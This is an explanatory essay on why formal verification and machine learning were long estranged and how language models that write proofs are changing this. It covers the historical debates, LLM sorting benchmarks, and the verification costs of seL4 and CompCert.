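# Formal methods and modern AI: why they were thought poor partners, and what has changed

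## What formal methods and machine learning each do

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying computer systems and proving that they meet their specifications. A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must do. In machine learning, the technique behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), engineers collect examples of the behaviour they want and fit a program to them, usually without writing down what the program must do in general. For decades, practitioners in each field saw little use in the other. Learned systems came without proofs, and proofs took so much work that few software projects could spare the labour. That has begun to change because language models can now write proofs. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who turned to software testing after years of struggling to make formal methods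 scale, says the step change came with the models of late 2025.

### Specifying and proving a sorting function

A specification for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers has to tie the output to the input as well as require the output to be in order. If it required only order, a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list would meet it, since an empty list contains no two neighbours in the wrong order.

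There is more than one way to get that wrong. F*'s *Case Study* of quicksort, a chapter of teaching material for the verification language F*, begins with the requirement that a number occur in the output exactly when it occurs in the input. That rules out the empty list, yet a program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The weakness is deliberate, and a later exercise repairs it by counting. The full specification then has two conditions. For every list x, if y is the output of the function on x:

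- y[i] ≤ y[i+1] at every position i before the last;
- every value occurs exactly as many times in y as in x.

The second condition requires y to be a permutation, or rearrangement, of x. The survey *The Symbiosis of Formal Methods and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the term validation for working out that both conditions are needed. Verification is the separate task of showing that a given program satisfies them.

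The specification applies to "every list", so testing cannot show that the function always meets it. A tester can run the function on a hundred lists, or on millions of random ones (known as fuzzing), but learns only how it behaves on those lists. A proof also covers the odd cases that nobody thought of testing, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*.

Induction allows a finite proof to cover infinitely many lists. Quicksort takes the first number of a list, the pivot, and splits the rest into the numbers below the pivot and the numbers at or above it. It sorts each part by the same method and puts the pivot between them. An empty list is already in order. For any longer list, the proof assumes that quicksort sorts all shorter lists correctly. Both parts are shorter than the whole list because neither contains the pivot, so quicksort sorts both correctly. Everything in the lower part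 is below the pivot and nothing in the upper part is, so the joined list is also in order. Splitting and joining don't add or lose any numbers. Since the proof for each length relies only on shorter lengths, it covers every list. Quicksort also eventually stops, because the parts keep getting shorter. This needs its own proof, since a function that never returns a wrong answer might still run forever.

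### The tools, and what people must supply

A person can follow that argument and still miss a gap in it. Formal methods use a machine to check the argument, and the tools differ in how much of it the human has to provide.

F* is an auto-active verifier, which means that the user annotates a program and a solver attempts the proofs. For the first version of quicksort, the user writes the specification, names the quantity that shrinks at each call (the length of the list) and states three lemmas, which are small auxiliary theorems about splitting and joining lists. An SMT solver does the rest. This is a program that decides automatically whether a logical formula over numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. To prove a claim, the solver looks for values that would make it false; if there are none, the claim holds. Sometimes the solver fails to reach an answer, and the user then has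 to add intermediate assertions until the proof succeeds. In the F* chapter, one step of the proof fails when the programmer writes the comparison with the pivot in a different but equivalent notation, because the translation into the solver's simpler logic loses the equivalence.

With a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, people write the proof and the program checks it mechanically. Spiwack (2026) writes in *Are we formal proofs yet?* that a proof assistant can handle any property that mathematics can express, but the user has to do all the work, and convincing a computer is much harder than convincing a person. Users get some help from tactics, which are commands that search for proof steps. According to the Rocq Prover documentation, an error in a tactic does no harm because tactics only assemble a complete proof object, which a small core program, the kernel,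 then accepts or rejects. *Type Checking in Lean 4* concludes that an arbitrarily complex program may produce a proof without anyone having to trust the program. Lean has several kernels by different programmers. Lean (2026) lists one in C++, two in Rust and one in Lean itself, so a user who doubts one can run another.

Model checking requires the least work from the user. It automatically explores all the states a system can reach to see whether a property holds. Donaldson recalls that when he first used it as a student, he described a communication protocol in one language, wrote the desired property in another, and got back a run of the protocol that broke the property, all without writing a proof. However, the number of states must stay manageable. A machine can try a sorting function on all 256 lists of four numbers between 1 and 4, but there are ten billion lists of ten numbers between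 1 and 10. Model checkers have cleverer methods than trying each case, but they face the same kind of growth, because the number of states typically multiplies with every component added to the system.

### What the proof covers and what it leaves out

Real sorting code is harder to verify than the textbook version. In *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, Beckert, Sanders, Ulbrich and colleagues (2024) verified a fast sorter of about 900 lines of Java. Their top-level specification takes eight lines and contains the same two conditions, order and rearrangement. They added about 2,500 lines of annotations to guide the prover. Many of these are invariants, properties that stay true throughout a loop or a system's run and that the proof relies on. The proof covers every permitted input and also rules out uncaught exceptions, arithmetic overflow, endless loops and stray writes to memory.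 The work revealed that the original version never finished when an array held the same value many times.

An attempted proof can fail because the program has a bug. De Gouw and de Boer tried to verify TimSort, the standard sorting routine of Java, Android and Python, but could not, because the routine turned out to contain a bug.

Beckert and colleagues also state that their proof assumes an array of no more than 2³¹ − 256 entries and a program that never runs out of memory or stack space. The specification doesn't cover speed, which they measured by experiment. On three kinds of processor, they found their sorter 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as Java's standard one on large inputs. A proof about the source code also doesn't cover the compiler or the processor. These belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to establish what it is meant to establish, including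 the checker, the specification, and the unverified code and hardware the program depends on.

An unwritten assumption is more dangerous. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described one in binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle. Jon Bentley had proved a version correct in his book *Programming Pearls*, and Bloch had written the same algorithm into Java's standard library. Both versions computed the middle position as (low + high) / 2. This is correct for mathematical integers, but a 32-bit integer in Java cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1. Once an array has about a billion entries, the sum can pass that limit and wrap round to a negative number. The bug was in the Java library for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Many versions of mergesort, a sorting method, had the same bug.

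Bentley's reasoning about averages was sound for mathematical integers, but the machine's integers had a fixed width. This is an example of the specification gap, the difference between what a formal specification says and what people wanted or what the world is like. Better tools can close this kind of gap once somebody knows to model the missing detail. SBV, a library that translates Haskell programs into questions for an SMT solver, automatically reports the overflow in Bloch's line if the variables are described as 32-bit integers.

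### Systems that learn from examples

A learned system has no line like (low + high) / 2 for anyone to inspect. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a big model has many billions of them. During training, an algorithm changes the parameters little by little so that the network's outputs come closer to the desired ones on a set of examples. Engineers then measure the network's performance on a sample of examples held back from training. The score carries over to new cases only to the extent that they resemble the sample.

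Engineers use examples because they often have no better statement of what a system should do. Nobody has written a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly those photographs with a pedestrian in them. Even ordinary software has parts that are hard to specify. Spiwack judged that the command-line interface of the small program he set out to verify could not really be specified.

Sorting does have a specification, so it allows a direct comparison. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next, and then trained further to do tasks. *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) tested seven LLMs on sorting 1,440 lists of between 2 and 256 items. It gave separate scores for order and faithfulness to the input, the two halves of the specification. On the basic tasks, Llama 3.1 scored 0.989 out of 1 for order but only 0.709 for faithfulness.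 Its lists were nearly always in order, but items were missing or new ones had appeared. The best model, o3-mini, scored 0.997 for order and 0.970 for faithfulness. Its typical mistake involved numbers written as words, which it was supposed to sort alphabetically. It often converted them to digits and returned a list that was in order but no longer contained the original items.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are several generations old, so their scores may not reflect how current models perform. A newer model might return all 1,440 lists without an error, but that would still show only that it handled those 1,440 lists correctly.

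The errors also reflect the training data. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tested whether a model could put a given selection of US presidents in chronological order. In 42 of 200 trials, the model left out at least one name from the selection, and the names it wrongly added were always those of other presidents. One explanation the paper offers is that the model relied on the complete list from its training data.

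Giving a model the specification in words helps but does not guarantee a correct result. In *SEPO* (2026), a study of automatic prompt improvement, the process added rules such as copying the words exactly to a small model's instructions for sorting lists of words. On a sample of 100 lists, the model correctly sorted 79% of those with up to five words and 31% of those with sixteen or more. The rules made errors less likely at each step, but the small chances of error added up over a long list.

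Herbold noticed that the summaries of o3-mini's reasoning sometimes included a remark that Python's own sorting function would be more convenient. An agent could have called that function, because an agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, reading the results and deciding its next step. The harness is the software that runs the agent's tools, checks its output and returns errors. When the tool is a proof assistant, the loop is roughly what Spiwack saw. The agent guesses an entire proof, runs the checker, finds that most of the proof fails, and revises it until the checker accepts it.

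### A common origin and two separate questions

Such a loop combines two fields that began close together. *The Symbiosis of Formal Methods and Artificial Intelligence* traces both to Alan Turing. In 1949 he presented a paper on checking a large program by attaching assertions to its intermediate states and showing that it terminates, the two steps also used in the proof of quicksort. A year later he published his essay on machine intelligence. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working with Cliff Shaw, had a theorem prover called the Logic Theorist, which is commonly counted as the first AI program. It proved theorems in formal logic from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*.

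For the next few decades much of AI remained symbolic. Researchers wrote down facts and rules by hand, as in the expert systems that appeared from about 1965, and the rules tended to fail on cases their writers had not foreseen. From the 1990s the field's focus moved to statistical learning, and after 2012 to large neural networks. Formal methods continued to rely on logic. Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969 redeveloped the ideas about programs that Turing had sketched and took them much further, and their successors built the tools described above.

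People who now talk about combining the two fields may be asking either of two questions, and answering one doesn't answer the other.

One question is whether AI can produce proofs about software. The AI's reliability matters little here, because the kernel rejects a wrong proof no matter who or what wrote it. Donaldson thinks a model's errors can at worst waste time and resources as long as the checker works, though he adds that no checker can catch a mistake in the statement of the theorem. For example, a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. That theorem is about the compression code and implies nothing about what the AI will do on its next task.

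The other question is whether anyone can prove things about a trained network, or a machine that contains one. Someone must first find a property worth proving. This may be possible for a robot. *The Symbiosis of Formal Methods and Artificial Intelligence* lists a 2019 study by Sun, Khedr and Shoukry on verifying the safety of a robot controlled by a neural network. For language models, Donaldson points to the software that runs them. A model computes its next word, or piece of a word, as a well-defined mathematical function of its parameters and the preceding text, so researchers can try to prove that a fast implementation computes exactly that function. The verified implementation would still reproduce the model's mistakes, such as dropping items from long lists, because the function itself produces them.

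## What each field held against the other

Three computer scientists published one of the two best-known attacks on formal methods in 1979, and a philosopher published the other in 1988. None of them was an AI researcher. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defended formal methods. In *Proving programs correct* (1985), a talk he had last given in 1962, he called it "a mathematical disgrace" that people debug programs by trying examples. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), he rejected the conclusions of both attacks.

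Making proofs easier to produce can resolve only some of the complaints on each side. Complaints about effort, such as that proofs take years of skilled work, go away if machines do the work. Complaints about principle, such as the claim that no proof can cover a physical machine, would stand even if proofs took no effort. Other complaints are about culture, meaning what the people in a field enjoy, admire and are willing to read. Easier proofs might change their habits, but would not show that their tastes were wrong.

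### Proofs that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that a written proof does little by itself to make mathematicians believe a theorem. A mathematician tells colleagues about the proof, referees read it, and other people restate the result, generalise it and use it in their own work. Confidence grows if the result survives all this. Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. In a more recent case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and nobody could find a mistake in either. A third group then produced another proof, which supported the American result.

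"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) argued that program proofs are too long, shallow and tedious ever to go through the reading and discussion by which mathematicians come to trust a theorem. It describes a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would ever read the proof, so the programmer would have to take the message on faith.

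De Millo and colleagues also thought that nobody could build such a verifier. Verification researchers had doubts too, and one group had proposed that teams of "grunt mathematicians" check the proof conditions instead. As a theoretical reason, De Millo and colleagues cited Albert Meyer's calculation that a computer able to decide every formula of up to a thousand bits in a certain simple theory would have to fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of protons.

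James Fetzer, the philosopher who wrote the 1988 attack, rejected the social argument. According to Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), Fetzer thought it confused proofs with sketches of proofs. Mathematicians publish sketches, and the social process decides which of them correspond to a full formal proof. A machine that checks the full proof does not need that process. McCarthy added that the founders of verification had expected from the beginning that the proofs would be too long and dull to check by hand, and had planned for a computer to check them.

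This is a good reply about checking. With a modern proof assistant, people have to trust only the kernel and the statement of the theorem, and both can go through the social process. Beckert and colleagues verified a Java sorter whose specification is eight lines long, short enough to fit on the paper napkin that mathematicians use to sketch ideas in the 1979 account. Meyer's result is also less damaging than it looks, because a verifier has to prove things only about the programs that people write, not decide every formula. Somebody still has to produce the 20,000 lines, which is laborious but possible.

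However, checking does not replace everything mathematicians get from a proof. De Millo and colleagues quote Yuri Manin's remark that a good proof is one that makes us wiser. A long proof that only a machine has checked may make nobody wiser. This complaint is about culture, and producing such proofs faster would strengthen it.

### Informal wishes and changing programs

A program starts as a description in ordinary language of what people want and ends as formal text, so someone has to take an informal step from one to the other. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that no formal proof can cover that step. This didn't bother them, but they wondered how people who insisted on formal rigour could accept it.

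They also thought that real specifications were nothing like those in textbooks. The payroll of the French National Railroad needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill and one for downhill. The specification of an operating system filled volumes, and no one believed that it was complete. They could not see how to begin specifying some useful programs. SYNCHEM, a program by Herbert Gelernter and colleagues, worked out ways to synthesise organic chemicals. It counted as working if it synthesised the chemical, but nobody had stated that standard formally in a way that a proof could use.

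McCarthy accepted that a specification may not describe what the customer wanted, and proposed that people specify the same program in more than one way. Anthony Hall, in *Seven Myths of Formal Methods* (1990), argued that ordinary engineers could use formal methods, because in practice the work is mostly writing specifications and the mathematics for this is easy. In Donaldson's experience, specifications are harder to write than Hall claimed, and many formal methods also require proofs, which can be a major challenge.

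The informal step, which creates the specification gap, is unavoidable in principle and will remain however little effort proofs take. Other methods require it too. A tester who runs a program on a million random inputs needs some way to tell whether each output is right. Testers call this the oracle problem, and Donaldson sees it as an intellectual link between fuzzing and formal methods.

A related worry in the 1979 paper is that comparing a program with a specification is informative only if people derived the two separately. In real projects, developers change the program based on what they know about the specification, and change the specification after seeing the program fail. A proof would still show that the two agree, but the agreement would be weaker evidence that either is what people wanted.

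Defenders of verification hoped to prove small algorithms correct and then assemble large systems from them. De Millo and colleagues replied that large systems aren't made of algorithms. By one estimate, more than half the code in a production system dealt with user interfaces and error messages. The system's specification might change daily, while an algorithm's could stay the same for centuries. Because changing a single bit can wreck a program, they saw no reason to think that a proof would carry over to a program that differed by one line.

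Donaldson quotes this passage as having anticipated a real problem. Adding one feature to seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, required about a person-year of re-verification. Auto-active verifiers have a similar problem, because renaming a variable or reordering assertions can make the solver fail on a proof it previously found. Amazon Web Services saw this in production projects using the verifier Dafny. Engineers on its verified authorization engine reported that the problem grew with the codebase until it delayed deployments.

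In 1979, De Millo and colleagues wrote of the "basic impossibility" of verifying any system large and flexible enough for a real-world task, and said that algorithms and production software differed in kind. The seL4 team has since verified a working system, changed it and verified it again. The remaining objection about change is that verifying software again after each change takes a lot of work.

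### The program and the machine

Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* raised an objection that no amount of work could remove. Its main target was Tony Hoare, who had written in 1969 that programming is an exact science, in that people can in principle find out all the consequences of running a program from its text by deduction alone. Fetzer replied that this holds for abstract objects such as algorithms, but that a running program is part of a physical system, and people learn about physical systems from experience, which never gives certainty. He called a proof about an abstract object an absolute verification. For anything physical, he thought, only a relative verification is possible, and it is never conclusive.

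Ten verification researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They accused him of attacking a straw man, since they knew of no one who had claimed that verification gives an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware. Fetzer answered that he had found that idea in Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra. He also denied having said that verification was useless, and said he meant that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program will perform.

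Other replies addressed the argument itself. Barwise describes one in which Bevier, Smith and Young took the analysis down to the logic gates. A physical AND gate doesn't always behave like the Boolean function it stands for, but they considered the difference small enough to ignore. Anyone who denied all connection between the gate and the function would have to deny that mathematical models can describe reality, which would rule out physical science.

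Barwise, a logician, treated program verification as applied mathematics. A theorem is about a model, and it holds for the world to the extent that the model fits. Usually no one can prove the fit, but there can be good evidence for it. He thought the evidence was better than average for computers, because people build them and know how they work. He also thought that verification researchers sometimes mistook a model for the thing modelled, an error he called the Fallacy of Identification.

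McCarthy listed ways that a program proved correct can still fail in practice. The machine may break down, the manual may describe it wrongly, the compiler may contain an error, the proof checker may be faulty, or the specification may not say what the customer wanted. All of these, except the breakdown of a correctly built machine, are errors in what is now called the trusted base.

His next example was a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification might require the program to clear an aircraft for landing only once the previous one has left the runway. This is purely mathematical, because it relates the program's outputs to its inputs. Another might require the aircraft to land safely, which depends on the sensors, the radio, whether the pilots obey, and whether any aircraft are not using the system. People can prove this only within a mathematical theory of all these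 things, and the proof will be only as good as the theory. Smith opens an essay on the limits of verification with a case where the theory was not good enough. A reflection from the moon misled a warning system because the designers had not predicted that this could happen.

More than thirty years later, Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, conceded that Fetzer's argument works against people who think that verification makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 developers do not think this. Gerwin Klein, one of them, told Paulson that they still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it doesn't cover, the system's timing, and whether its programming interface is what they intended.

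Some people did hold the ambition Fetzer attacked, however, even if his ten critics did not. McCarthy described the goal of verification as eliminating the testing of programs on cases. De Millo and colleagues quote the designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, who made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected programmers to verify every Euclid program. De Millo and colleagues warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who are sure that a system cannot fail remove the safeguards that would have limited the damage.

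Testing has its own weakness, because software that works well in tests can still fail under untested conditions. Paulson compares software to a car. Someone who drives a real car for a short while can predict fairly well how it will do on a steep hill, but software is more like a car that drives beautifully and yet might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

Fetzer's objection of principle is correct, but it limits what a proof means without making the proof worthless. The later dispute about it is largely over words. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, calls the mathematical object a "program" and the thing that runs "code", and uses this distinction to reject the claim that verification is impossible. The blogger egdaylight defends Fetzer with nearly the same distinction, and concludes that people can prove properties only of a mathematical model of a program.

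### Managers, programmers and doubts within the field

Most people who decided against formal methods had simpler reasons. In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Pomerantz, a business computing manager, thanked the journal for the clear, symbol-free article by De Millo and colleagues. He said it was of practical value to him because it explained why he should not look for proofs that his company's programs were correct. In an online exchange between programmers (Decot and Flame Bait, 1990), Decot gave three reasons why people did not prove programs correct: theorem provers were slow and expensive, programmers were too lazy to write invariants, and efficient compilers for suitable languages were hard to get. Flame Bait doubted that anyone could write a program prover and cited Fetzer's article, although Fetzer's argument was about what a proof means.

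The attacks may have done lasting harm to the field. Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that the 1979 paper reduced funding for program verification and discouraged students from entering it. The size of the effect is unclear, since Barwise still called verification a big business in 1989, with millions of dollars spent on it every year.

Lamport, in a later note on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), grants that the paper made excellent observations but objects that it gave readers a false choice. One option was sensible engineering without any verification, and the other was an unrealistic view held only by the most naive verifiers, though he admits there were quite a few of them. The paper still divides opinion. Lipton, one of its three authors, recounts in *a polemical overreach* (2019) that Harry Lewis of Harvard wanted to include it in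 a collection of classic papers, and that a colleague of Lewis objected to its "polemical overreach".

Hall's seven myths partly reflect what practitioners believed in 1990, including that formal methods raise the cost of development, that clients cannot understand them and that nobody uses them on real projects. Hall rejected these beliefs based on his experience in industry. He also listed as a myth the belief that formal methods can guarantee perfect software, so he was correcting enthusiasts as well as sceptics.

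Hoare made a larger concession in his 1996 paper *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* He answered that software developers had succeeded in the same way as other engineers, by reviewing designs, testing systematically, repairing faults in products already in use, and building in more protection than they strictly needed. Proof had played only a small direct part, although Hoare thought that the theory behind it had given programmers useful concepts. This is close to what De Millo and colleagues had recommended. If ordinary methods make software reliable enough for most purposes, proofs that take a great deal of work are not worth doing, though they might be if they took much less.

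People in the field said similar things to each other. When Donaldson was a doctoral student working on formal methods, a fellow student told him that nobody would ever use them. A colleague in the field later advised him to leave it if he wanted his work to have an impact. One of his own students had to put up with the joke that a paper had nearly as many authors as the program it verified had lines. Donaldson also blames academic incentives. Making a method work on real programming languages takes a lot of tool-building, which he thinks universities undervalue.

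### Logic as a way to build intelligence

AI researchers mostly argued about a different use of logic. McCarthy and others hoped to write down common-sense knowledge as axioms, from which a machine would deduce what to believe and do. Drew McDermott had promoted this programme in papers and a textbook, but he gave it up in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). He had come to reject its assumption that a large part of thinking is deduction, or close to it. For example, a doctor who infers a disease from a patient's symptoms picks a likely explanation, which the symptoms do not logically imply.

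Experience with expert systems supported the same conclusion, since their hand-written rules were brittle and adding more took more expert labour. Researchers also had to develop new search heuristics for each domain, because a rule for evaluating chess positions doesn't help with recognising speech. Richard Sutton later used this history to make a general argument for methods that improve with more computing power.

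None of this counts against verifying software. McDermott's argument is about how a mind reaches its conclusions, while a proof about a sorting function shows only that its output is right, however the programmer arrived at the code. But part of the estrangement was cultural. AI researchers had come to associate "formal" with a research programme that had disappointed them, and this probably made them less interested in formal methods of any kind.

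### Programs whose behaviour nobody can state

The first objection to AI from the formal methods side was that its programs lacked a specification. David Parnas, a software engineering researcher, resigned in 1985 from a panel advising on the computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned American defence against nuclear missiles. In the essays explaining his decision, he wrote that people build heuristic programs by trying the program, adding a rule for a case it handles badly, and trying again. This produces a program whose behaviour they understand poorly and cannot easily predict.

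In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Parnas applied much the same standard to newer methods, including statistical ones, and argued that people cannot trust a device unless they know how it works. In 1985 he had argued that verification could not make missile-defence software reliable either, because nobody could write the specification that a proof would need. His objection to AI is therefore one of principle, and making proofs easier would not answer it if nobody can state what a program should do.

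Ali Rahimi, himself a machine learning researcher, made a different complaint when he accepted an award at the field's main conference in December 2017. He said that machine learning had become alchemy, because researchers were using techniques that worked without finding out why. Alchemists had made real discoveries, in metallurgy and glassmaking for instance, but had worked from wrong theories. Rahimi thought alchemy was acceptable for photo-sharing services but not for systems used in health care. Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, replied that engineering often comes before theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics.

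De Millo and colleagues had defended programmers in the same way. Their example was Reverse Cuthill-McKee, a numerical algorithm that everyone knew from experience to be better than the plain version, and that people used for years before anyone could show why. They also used alchemy to make the opposite point from Rahimi's, quoting Jacob Bronowski's warning that a science is stifled if it orders its ideas too early, as alchemy had damaged early chemistry. Rahimi and LeCun were having a cultural argument about how much explanation a field should expect from its members.

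Critics of neural networks could also point to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, but an image classifier gives a wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that they could make such images. In the best-known example, published by Goodfellow and colleagues a year later, a network correctly labels a photograph as a panda. The researchers then use the network's parameters to compute a tiny change to each pixel that pushes the output away from the right label. A person still sees the same panda, but the network labels the new picture a gibbon with very high confidence.

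A classifier can score well on held-out photographs and still fail on adversarial examples, because nobody chose the held-out photographs to cause errors. Adversarial examples also suggest a partial answer to Parnas. Although nobody can specify what a panda looks like in pixels, we can still require that very small changes to a given photograph not change its label. This is one of the few properties of an image classifier that a person could try to prove, and how much such a proof can cover depends partly on how much computation it needs.

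Formal methods researchers have also disliked language models. In Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar*, an intern at the company, which specialises in formal methods, describes this dislike. The intern had moral qualms about plagiarism and the environment, and also thought the models "clumsy and inelegant", like monkeys on typewriters. The intern then built a tool in which a model writes annotations for C code and separate software tests them. It worked much better than expected, even with older models. The intern now occasionally and warily recommends language models to colleagues for some formal methods research, but still finds them clumsy and inelegant.

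## What verified software cost before language models

A few teams that verified large programs recorded how many lines of proof they wrote and how long the work took. Their records are evidence for or against the claim that formal methods do not scale. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) divides this claim into four problems, as they stood before the recent advances in AI: the length of proofs, the limits of automatic algorithms, the work of building tools for real programming languages, and the difficulty of finding and organising skilled teams.

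### The proofs of seL4 and CompCert

seL4 is an operating-system kernel that provides only basic services, such as memory protection and message passing between programs. It has 8,700 lines of C. The proof, which Klein (2009) describes, connects three accounts of seL4 in the proof assistant Isabelle. An abstract specification of 4,900 lines gives the effect of each operation. A longer executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code adds the low-level detail. The team proved that the C code does nothing that the executable specification rules out, and that the executable specification does nothing that the abstract one rules out. These steps took 55,000 and 110,000 lines of proof, or 19 lines of proof for each line of C.

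Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years. Nine of these went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 went into the proof itself. Designing and programming seL4 took only 2.2 person-years, so even without the tools, the proof took five times as much work as the software. At 11 person-years for the proof, one person verifies about 790 lines of C a year. The proof left out 1,200 lines of C that start the machine and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4.

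More than half of the 11 person-years went into invariants, of which the team proved over 150. For example, if a program holds a permission to reply to a thread, that thread must be waiting for a reply. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so the effort to re-verify seL4 after a change depended on how many invariants the change affected as well as how much code it touched. Local changes such as optimisations took little effort, roughly in proportion to their size. A new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to build and less than a person-week to verify. Interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

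The feature mentioned earlier that took a person-year changed less than 5% of the code. It introduced single-use permissions that seL4 creates when a message arrives and deletes after the reply. The existing proof relied on strict rules about when permissions could be created and deleted. Some conditions the new code needed turned out to be false, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that the team kept the proof current as seL4 evolved over almost a decade.

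*Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) puts the cost of verified software at about five times that of good ordinary engineering, but below that of full certification for high-security use. How far below is doubtful. In slides from the year of the proof, Heiser (2009) compared $6 million for verifying seL4 with $87 million for certifying it. Nobody had paid the $87 million, which came from a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line. Slides titled *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) give $400 per line for seL4 and $1,000 for Integrity, a commercial operating-system kernel that did go through such a certification. By these later figures, certification costs two and a half times as much as verification, rather than about fifteen times.

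CompCert, a verified C compiler, needed much less proof for each line of code. Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that CompCert's proof guarantees that safety properties proved about a C program also hold for the compiled code. In Donaldson's breakdown, CompCert has about 6,000 lines of compiler, 4,000 lines defining what programs in the various languages mean, and 32,000 lines of proof, or a little over five lines of proof for each line of compiler. Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) reports that the whole development had reached 50,000 lines and taken 4 person-years.

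The CompCert project produced 12,500 lines per person-year, including the compiler itself, and the seL4 project produced a similar 15,000. The seL4 proof took longer mainly because it had more lines.

### Why large specifications cost so much

The length of a proof depends on what it proves as well as on the size of the code, so these ratios don't show that the CompCert proof was nearly four times as efficient. Gernot Heiser, one of the seL4 team, calls the ratio of proof to code meaningless in the microkerneldude blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025). He notes that, for the same sorting code, a proof that the output is in order is shorter than a proof of the full specification. The seL4 proofs had grown to over 600,000 lines by 2017, partly because researchers had proved further properties, such as confidentiality, about code that was still about 10,000 lines long.

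Heiser compares systems by the size of their specifications as well. The microkerneldude post includes these figures, in thousands of lines, for seL4 and three other verified pieces of operating-system software:

| System | Tool | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Isabelle | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | Rocq | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
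| SeKVM | Rocq | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | Dafny | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

seL4 has the most proof for its code, but also by far the largest specification. CertiKOS has twice as much proof as seL4 for each line of specification. Even this second ratio is a fair comparison only if proofs grow in proportion to specifications, and the evidence is that they grow faster.

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, studied 15,018 lemmas with more than 215,000 lines of proof. The lemmas came from four parts of the seL4 proofs and two other Isabelle projects. To measure a lemma's statement, they counted all the distinct definitions it depends on, directly or through other definitions. To measure its proof, they counted the lines needed to prove the lemma and every other lemma it relies on.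 In all six projects, the size of the proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement:

proof size ≈ c × (statement size)²

Here c is a constant that differs widely between projects. Doubling the size of a statement quadruples the length of its proof. In other data from seL4, effort grows in proportion to lines of proof, so an operating-system kernel with a specification twice the size of seL4's would take about 44 person-years to verify, rather than the 22 expected if effort grew in proportion to the specification.

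Matichuk (2018) argues in *Automation for Proof Engineering* that verifying n properties over k lines of code takes about n × k lines of proof, and that a larger system usually has more properties as well as more code. Proof therefore tends to grow faster than code. This fits seL4, where every operation had to preserve every invariant.

The evidence for the square law is good but not conclusive. Across the six projects, R², the share of the variation in proof size that the curve accounts for, ranged from 0.154 to 0.845. The poor fits arose because engineers often state a lemma in more detail than it needs. When the researchers ignored definitions that the proof never used, R² rose to between 0.73 and 0.937. But nobody can be sure which definitions a proof will use until someone has written it, so the better fit is more useful for explaining old projects than for predicting new ones. A wider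 study by Blanchette and others, which Klein and colleagues cite, examined about 200 articles in Isabelle's public archive of proofs. The curve fitted only about 50 of them well, but software verification was the best represented kind of work among those.

If the square law holds, the way to limit verification effort is to divide a system into parts. Suppose verifying a specification of size S takes effort V = cS². Splitting it into k independent parts of equal size reduces the effort to k × c(S/k)² = V/k. A program of a million lines is about 115 times as large as seL4. If its parts were as interdependent as seL4's and its specification grew in proportion, the square law would give about 145,000 person-years. Divided into 115 independent parts the size of seL4, it would take about 1,300. Neither number is a forecast, since nobody has data on verified programs near this size.

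Heiser warns that verifying a program in parts saves less effort in practice, because the specifications of the parts add up to more than the specification of the whole, and someone has to prove that the parts work together. He also doubts that it would help at all with seL4, whose parts are almost all connected to one another. So the effort needed to verify a large program depends heavily on how far its designers can separate its parts, as well as on its length.

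### Where automatic checking stops

The main obstacle to model checking is state explosion, the exponential growth of a system's states as it gains components. Ten processes with five states each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combined states. Donaldson reviews several techniques for reducing this number, all of which depend on the system having a suitable structure.

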